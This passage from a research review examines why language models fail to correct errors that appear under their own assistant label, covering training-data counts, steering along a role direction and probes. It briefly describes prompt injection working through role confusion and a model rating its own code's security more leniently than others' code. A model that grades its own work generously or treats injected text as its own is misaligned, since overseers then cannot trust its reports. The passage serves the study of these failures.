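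The main tests have no version in which the user makes the claim, so they don't show whether the assistant label makes a model more or less likely to defend it. Moving the claim to the user's turn wouldn't be enough, because a user who then asked "Are you sure?" would seem to be questioning their own words, and the model would have no position to defend. A fairer comparison would have a third speaker dispute the claim in both versions and then ask the model who is right.

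### Ordinary conversations without the assistant's words

Planted errors don't show how much a model's earlier replies affect its work in general. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write the final answer again.

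Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new history was also much shorter, which might have helped by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" in 264 of the conversations until each reply was as long as the original. In this subset, the gain was 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so the shorter history did not explain the gain.

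The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions, but lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, where those replies presumably contained useful code. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149 without its earlier replies. On tasks marked simply right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

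Some of those reversals may be chance. Li and colleagues also replaced single replies in 237 conversations that had gone badly, then repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects. Only 43 of them had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Even in these conversations, replacing one reply usually made no difference. On average, it improved the final score in 31.5 percent of positions and lowered it in 10.8 percent.

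The five models scored between 0.137 and 0.224 points lower on average when they received a task piece by piece instead of all at once. The 0.027 gain is small compared with that loss. Models may still often build on their own errors, since deleting a reply also removes whatever was useful in it and the average reflects only the net effect.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 103 school mathematics problems that a user revealed in stages. Accuracy partly recovered when they removed the model's earlier replies from the conversation. In some cases, the model had invented a detail early on and then used it in later turns.

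They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in real users' conversations. It flagged 104, about 14 percent, for carrying over something unsuitable from an earlier assistant reply. In 39 cases GPT-5.2 had stuck to an earlier approach despite the user's new instructions, in 30 it had reused unsuitable code, and in 27 it had repeated a false fact. Those 27 are under 4 percent of all replies, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model builds on a false fact when one is present, because many conversations will have contained none.

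GPT-4 models wrote the earlier replies, but GPT-5.2 still repeated their mistakes. So a model can build on an error that carries the assistant label even if it didn't make the error.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated passages of the same length, all 96 problems in these three categories disappeared. This makes length an unlikely cause, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random encyclopedia passage doesn't contain the false fact that the model would have repeated. In one case, GPT-5.2 rejected the unrelated text even though it accepted it as its own and apologised for it.

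These studies remove the assistant's text instead of moving it into a user message, so they don't isolate the effect of the assistant label. In the train example, replacing the assistant's "2 hours 25 minutes" with "Acknowledged" would probably lead the model to work out the duration from the clock times and answer 60 km/h. That would show that the false duration had affected the answer, but deleting the same sentence from a user's message might help just as much. To measure the label's effect in ordinary conversations, researchers would have to move the original reply, errors included, into a user message and compare the final answers.

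## How training and internal role signals produce the asymmetry

Researchers have studied training's effect on how models treat errors under the assistant label by examining post-training data and retraining models on different kinds of it. A few have also measured what changes inside a model when an error moves from one role to the other.

### Correction words in training data

Tsui counted words that often begin a correction, such as "Wait", "No", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", in eight datasets that developers use for post-training.

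| Dataset | Median per example | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary instruction and preference datasets | 0 | 1 |
| s1K-1.1 (reasoning problems) | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts (reasoning traces) | 30 | 202 |
| OpenThoughts3 (reasoning traces) | 170 | 278 |

According to Tsui, people who write or choose answers for training favour polished text without false starts, and this preference carries over into datasets generated by other models. Such data contain hardly any examples of an assistant correcting its own mistake. Reasoning traces do contain mistakes and reversals, because developers rewarded the models that produced them for reaching the right answer by any route.

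The counts are not adjusted for length, and reasoning traces are far longer than ordinary answers. The counts also include "But" and "However", which often introduce a contrast rather than a correction. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference between 0 and 170.

A shortage of correction words is a less clear explanation for the asymmetry. By this measure, ordinary training data has few corrections of any kind, so models might be expected to be bad at correcting both users and themselves. The difference may arise because an assistant can correct a user without any of the counted words. In Tsui's example, the model's reply to a user's wrong sum begins "I'm afraid that's not correct". A better test would count how often the assistant in the training data rejects a user's statements and how often it rejects its own.

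Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives a model plenty of practice at responding to messages from outside and very little at treating its own reasoning as something to respond to. They didn't train any models to test this, so it remains a hypothesis that fits their relabelling results.

### Training on reasoning traces

Tsui tested the effect of training data by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had one of the largest blind spots, on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts. The training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. The blind spot fell by 76.0 percent on average.

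More than 98 percent of the training examples were not about mathematics, because Tsui's limit of 1,024 tokens excluded most of the mathematical traces. The model still became much better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a general habit of correction rather than more mathematics. As a control, Tsui trained on the same data with the error-correcting content removed, and concluded that this content accounts for much of the improvement. The control data still included a kind of correction, because the solutions ruled out wrong multiple-choice options one by one.

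Tsui also tested two Llama models that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger reasoning model, R1, by training them on about 600,000 of R1's reasoning traces. Their blind spots were on average 84.1 percent smaller than those of the Llama models Tsui compared them with. Each cell below gives accuracy when the error is in the assistant's turn, followed by accuracy when it is in the user's message.

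| Model | Trivial questions | School word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.6%, 79.7% | 1.9%, 65.2% | 2.0%, 18.1% |
| The same model after 5,306 traces | 61.9%, 67.8% | 36.3%, 55.6% | 23.2%, 29.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.2%, 90.6% | 59.9%, 69.2% | 48.9%, 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 85.0%, 95.8% | 91.6%, 88.9% | 65.6%, 62.5% |

The blind spot is a ratio, so it also shrinks when a model gets worse at handling the user's errors. This happened to Tsui's retrained model on the two easier datasets. If its accuracy on trivial questions with the error in the user's message had stayed at 79.7 percent, its blind spot there would have been 22 percent instead of 9. But most of the improvement is real. On the school problems, the model went from almost never correcting an error in its own turn to correcting more than a third.

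The smaller distilled model still had a blind spot of 49 percent on the trivial questions. Its overall reduction was about 77 percent, hardly more than Tsui achieved with 5,306 traces, although its accuracy was mostly higher. DeepSeek also trained it from the base version of Llama, whereas Tsui compared it with the instruction-tuned version in the first row.

Tsui treats these results as causal evidence that the blind spot comes from the make-up of the training data. The results show that adding reasoning traces reduces the blind spot, but this could happen even if a lack of such traces didn't cause it. To test the cause, a researcher could train two copies of a base model on the same conversations and include self-corrections in only one.

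The Qwen3 models correct far more errors with reasoning on than with it off, although the weights are the same. A model can therefore learn to correct itself in one mode but not in the other. Tsui's explanation is that the chat template signals which mode applies, and the model has learned a separate writing style for each.

Adding "Wait" after the error brought standard models close to the accuracy of their reasoning counterparts. Phi-4 rose from 32.5 to 70.1 percent, compared with 70.7 percent for its reasoning version. Qwen3-32B reached 79.3 percent, still below its 89.4 percent in reasoning mode. On these planted errors, much of the benefit of reasoning training seems to come from making models more likely to start checking. The word "Wait" isn't essential, since Qwen3-32B's most common openings in reasoning mode were "After", "The" and "I", although QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, began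 with "Wait" on 73 percent of the school problems.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a rival account based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes a new one. The theory describes how a small change at each step affects the next, and multiplies these effects to calculate how an early error spreads. The theory would have to explain why errors persist when Qwen3's reasoning is off but not when it is on, since the weights are the same. But how an error spreads depends on the text as well as the weights, so this account and Tsui's could both be right, with training shaping the process the theory describes.

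### How preference data favours the user

Pan and colleagues used similar experiments to find out why chat models side with the user when the user and the assistant contradict each other. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on several public datasets and measured how the models' user–assistant bias changed.

Two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, contain pairs of replies labelled by which one people or an AI judge preferred. Pan and colleagues trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Both datasets made both models favour the user more. For three datasets of worked solutions, Open Platypus, LIMO and s1K-1.1, they used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. These datasets made both models favour the user less.

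The training method therefore changed along with the data. DPO can't be the whole explanation, because Pan and colleagues also used it to make models favour the assistant. Supervised fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to remove the bias, which fell only slightly when they used that method with a dataset designed to reduce sycophancy. Still, the cleanest comparison would use one method for every dataset.

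Correction words probably don't explain the drop in user bias. Tsui counted none in at least half of the s1K-1.1 examples. Open Platypus is a mixture of human solutions and ordinary step-by-step answers, none of them from reasoning models. Reasoning data might therefore reduce the blind spot and the user bias for different reasons.

Pan and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning teaches a model to rely on its own reasoning as a source of information. They also read 100 traces from each of two reasoning models and sorted them by how the model settled on a value.

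| How the model chose | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Took the latest value, whoever stated it | 45 | 20 |
| Looked for a hidden pattern, then took the latest value | 43 | 45 |
| Preferred the assistant's value | 2 | 7 |
| Preferred the user's value | 0 | 9 |
| Gave no clear reason | 10 | 19 |

In the second category, the models looked for a rule that would produce the numbers, such as a linear formula or a character code, and stopped without finding one. Altogether, 88 of QwQ's traces and 65 of the distilled Llama's ended with the latest value, regardless of speaker.

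Scores near zero therefore don't show that these models treated the two speakers as equally reliable. Taking the latest value is sensible for the colour of an imaginary chair, but it would also lead a model to replace a true claim with a later false one.

A written trace may not reveal what determined the answer, and the categories are sometimes hard to tell apart. Pan and colleagues classify one trace about the green or yellow chair as a preference for the assistant. In it, the model answers "yellow" because the assistant said so last, but the latest-value rule gives the same answer.

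For the targeted training, Pan and colleagues used about 5,000 conversations like those in their test, marking either the user's value or the assistant's as the preferred answer. The bias shifted towards whichever one they marked. Training on symbols also changed the models' answers about colours, and vice versa. The models' scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions changed very little.

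The effect also carried over to two sets of debates. In one, a user and an assistant argued for different philosophical positions, and the model then chose among those and a third that neither had defended. In the other, they exchanged arguments, rebuttals and conclusions on policy questions such as whether to enlarge the US Supreme Court. Models trained to favour the assistant sided with the user less often, and Llama-3.1-8B came to favour the assistant in the philosophical debates. Models trained to favour the user sided with the user more often.

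So a preference learned from arbitrary colours can affect what a model concludes from a long argument. This is strong evidence that training can attach weight to a role in general, not only to a particular kind of claim. But the debates mostly concern opinions, so they don't show whether the same training would make a model better or worse at rejecting a false claim.

### Reasoning models that remain sensitive to roles

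Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security risk of code. They found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias, the model's tendency to judge its own work less strictly than others' work. The bias did weaken with longer reasoning in some cases, which they suggest may be because the conversation then looked less like one the model would have produced.

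That result doesn't contradict Tsui's, because the two studies varied different things. Tsui compared models with different training or in different modes, whereas Khullar and colleagues gave one model a larger or smaller reasoning allowance. A model might learn to notice a wrong sum as it reasons and still rate its own code too generously. Reasoning models also use much of their reasoning to work towards an answer rather than to look for faults in an earlier one.

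Qwen3-30B looks like a clearer exception, since it gained 30 percentage points from Chen and colleagues' memory note even in reasoning mode. But the other copies barely changed the rate, which fell by 3.3 points with a plain user message, rose by 3.3 with a user message beginning with "Wait", and stayed the same with a tool result. If the assistant label had been the obstacle, putting the claim in a user message should have helped too. The gain therefore seems to come from some feature of the memory note, such as its wording or its place in a system message, rather than from taking the claim out of the model's own turn.

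DeepSeek-R1's perfect score in the same experiment leaves no room to detect an effect of the label. Each condition also had only 10 to 13 trials. A model that corrects 80 percent of its errors would correct 12 out of 12 about 7 percent of the time.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *SIRIS* (2026) provides more recent evidence on a related ability, from thirteen models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models decided whether to follow research recommendations from a flawed simulator, then reviewed their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its choices and made 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 but made 15 new errors, a net gain of only two. GPT-6 Astra improved mainly by restoring good recommendations it had wrongly rejected.

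These models readily revised their own decisions when asked. Only a role swap could show whether they would have revised the same decisions more often, or more accurately, if the decisions had come from a user.

### Finding a direction for the role

Training must change something inside a model for the assistant label to matter. As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer updates that list in turn. The list encodes information about the token and its context, which can include who is speaking.

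Tsui looked for the effect of the role in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in three steps:

1. Give the model the same error in the assistant's turn and in the user's message, and record the residual stream at the last token of the error each time.
2. Subtract the user version from the assistant version. The question and the error have the same wording in both, so most of what they have in common cancels out.
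3. Average the differences over all N problems, which gives the role direction:

d = (1/N) Σ (h_assistant − h_user),

where h is the list of numbers at that token.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in the assistant condition and (1, 2) in the user condition. The direction would be the difference, (2, −1). Subtracting it from the average assistant state would give (1, 2), the average user state.

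Tsui calculated a direction separately for each dataset and found that, from the middle layers onwards, the directions were far more similar than expected by chance, so the direction doesn't depend on the content of a particular set of problems.

Tsui then steered the model, which means changing these numbers while it runs. With the error in the assistant's turn, Tsui added αd to the residual stream at layer 13, at the last token of the error. A negative α pushes the model towards the state it has when the user makes the error. An α of −1 covers the average distance between the two states, and −3 goes three times as far. The controls were the same direction reversed and a random direction of the same length. Tsui took d from the school word problems and applied it to all three datasets. The table gives accuracy at α = −3.

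| Model and task | No steering | Role direction | Reversed | Random | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trivial | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Llama, school | 1.9% | 25.8% | 0% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama, harder | 2.0% | 13.4% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, trivial | 55.9% | 63.3% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, school | 19.0% | 31.4% | 16.3% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen, harder | 14.1% | 20.5% | 10.0% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

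Steering with the role direction did significantly better than steering with a random direction in five of the six rows. The exception was Qwen on trivial questions, where the blind spot was already small and the reversed direction worked just as well. The prompt was the same in every steered condition, so the improvement must come from the change inside the model. This is the best evidence that something linked to the role affects whether a model corrects an error.

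It explains only part of the difference. On the school problems, steering at this strength recovered 38 percent of the gap between the two roles for Llama and 18 percent for Qwen. On Llama's trivial questions, steering raised accuracy by 35 points compared with no steering. The gain is 49 points when measured against the random-direction control, because the random direction itself reduced accuracy from 13.6 percent to zero.

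The clear gains in accuracy came from pushing the model well beyond the state that a real user message normally produces. An α of −1, which covers the whole average distance between the roles, raised Llama's accuracy on the school problems only from 1.9 to 3.4 percent. It raised Qwen's from 19.0 to 25.6 percent, but a random push of the same size raised it to 22.6 percent.

Tsui may have needed a larger push than normal because the intervention changed only one token at one layer, while the rest of the conversation still carried the assistant label. But a push that large might also have effects that a user's message doesn't. Applying a normal-sized push to every token of the error would help distinguish these two possibilities.

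### What the direction may combine

The role and the turn boundary change together in Tsui's comparison, so the role direction may encode that a reply is due as well as who is speaking.

Tsui observed that at the strongest setting, an α of −5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant message before it corrected the error, as if its own text had become a user's message that needed an answer. The direction could therefore represent the speaker, the end of a turn, or both. A researcher could separate the two by calculating the direction from a finished assistant message and a user message with the same words, so that the model starts a new message in both cases.

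The direction could also overlap with the model's assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction linked to this default persona and finds that a model's position along it can drift during a conversation even though the labels work as usual. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's internal activity into features and compares the assistant with roleplay personas and characters in stories. The roleplay personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant that the story characters lacked.

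A model therefore seems to represent its persona partly independently of the label on the text. Errors in the assistant's turn might evoke that persona more strongly than errors in the user's message, and Tsui's role direction would then partly reflect the persona. Measuring the angle between that direction and the Assistant Axis in the same model would show how much they overlap.

### Why "Wait" seems to work differently

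The word "Wait" might improve correction by moving the model towards the state it has when a user makes the error. Tsui tested this by measuring how the word changed the residual stream at layer 13 and projecting that change onto the role direction. If the change is Δ, the usual formula for the projection is

effective α = (Δ · d) ÷ (d · d),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. A value of −1 would mean that "Wait" moved the model all the way from the assistant state to the average user state, as far as this direction is concerned. A value of 0 would mean that it didn't move the model along the direction at all.

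On average, "Wait" covered about 9 percent of the distance in Llama (−0.09) and 1 percent in Qwen (−0.01), yet it substantially improved correction in both. Steering by the full distance had little effect, so these small movements can hardly explain the improvement.

Tsui concludes that there are at least two nearly independent ways to start a correction. One depends on the role, and the other probably comes from general text, in which people often reconsider after writing "Wait". This is plausible, but the measurement covers one layer of two fairly small models. "Wait" could still affect role information in later layers, or in the tokens that the model writes next.

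The result also doesn't show how fine-tuning on reasoning traces works. It could weaken the effect of the role, or it could make the model more likely to produce something like "Wait" unprompted. Recalculating the role direction in the retrained model and measuring how far apart the two states are would help distinguish these possibilities.

### A probe that predicted nothing

Chen and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B on the 30 arithmetic tasks from their relabelling experiment in all five conditions, and recorded 8,192 numbers from the model's final layer for each of the 150 trials. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the model would name the error. They tested the probe on each task after training it on the other 29.

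The probe was right 57.3 percent of the time. Always predicting failure would have been equally accurate, since Qwen failed to name the error in 86 of the 150 trials. Relabelling shifted the numbers slightly, but they didn't help the probe predict which trials would succeed.

This doesn't contradict the steering result. Tsui measured a difference between roles at one token in an early-to-middle layer and tested the effect of changing it. Chen and colleagues averaged the final layer over the last part of the prompt and tried to predict the outcome of individual trials. A signal that matters at layer 13 may no longer be detectable in that final-layer average.

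The probe also seems to have been too weak to find much. The memory note led to a correction in 21 of 30 trials, and each of the other conditions did so in fewer than half. Predicting a correction for the memory note and none for the other conditions would therefore have been right in 98 of the 150 trials, or 65.3 percent. The probe was less accurate than that, so it did not make good use even of the differences between conditions. This is not surprising with only 150 examples and 8,192 numbers for each. Chen and colleagues call the finding partial and say that a proper test would examine each layer separately or change its activity directly, for which they lacked the computing power.

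### Style as a clue to the speaker

Both studies treat the label as the model's cue to who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* suggests that the style of the text can matter more. The researchers put each passage of ordinary web text under five labels in turn (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained probes to identify the label from the model's internal activity. The wording was identical under every label, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label.

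The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b that included the model's reasoning. With the correct labels, the average probability the probe gave for text being reasoning was 85 percent for the model's reasoning and 5 percent or less for the user's and assistant's messages. For the model's reasoning, the average was still 83 percent when the researchers removed all the labels, and 85 percent when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's.

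Text that sounds like reasoning produces much the same internal signal as text with the reasoning label, even when its own label is different. The researchers found a similar effect in other models when they put user-style text under the tool label. A probe shows only what information is present, not whether the model uses it to decide whether to correct an error. If the model does use it, moving a claim to another role may change the apparent speaker less than experimenters assume.

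Style can't explain Tsui's role direction, because the wording was the same in both conditions. The label, or the turn boundary that came with it, must have had its own effect. Style could still make that effect larger or smaller, for instance when a planted error doesn't sound like the model.

The relative importance of label and style may change during training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) cites a study by G. and Lindsey of a model whose intermediate versions are available. They found that supervised fine-tuning taught the model to recognise its own text only under the assistant label, and that DPO then extended this ability to text without that label. If so, a finished chat model can recognise its own writing in a user's message, even though an earlier version could not.

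This might be one reason why Tsui's models caught so few of their own natural errors when these appeared in the user's message. The models may have lacked the knowledge to spot the errors, but the text may also still have sounded like their own. An experimenter could check by rewriting each faulty solution in a different style, keeping the error, before moving it to the user's message. If the models then caught many more errors, style would be part of the explanation.
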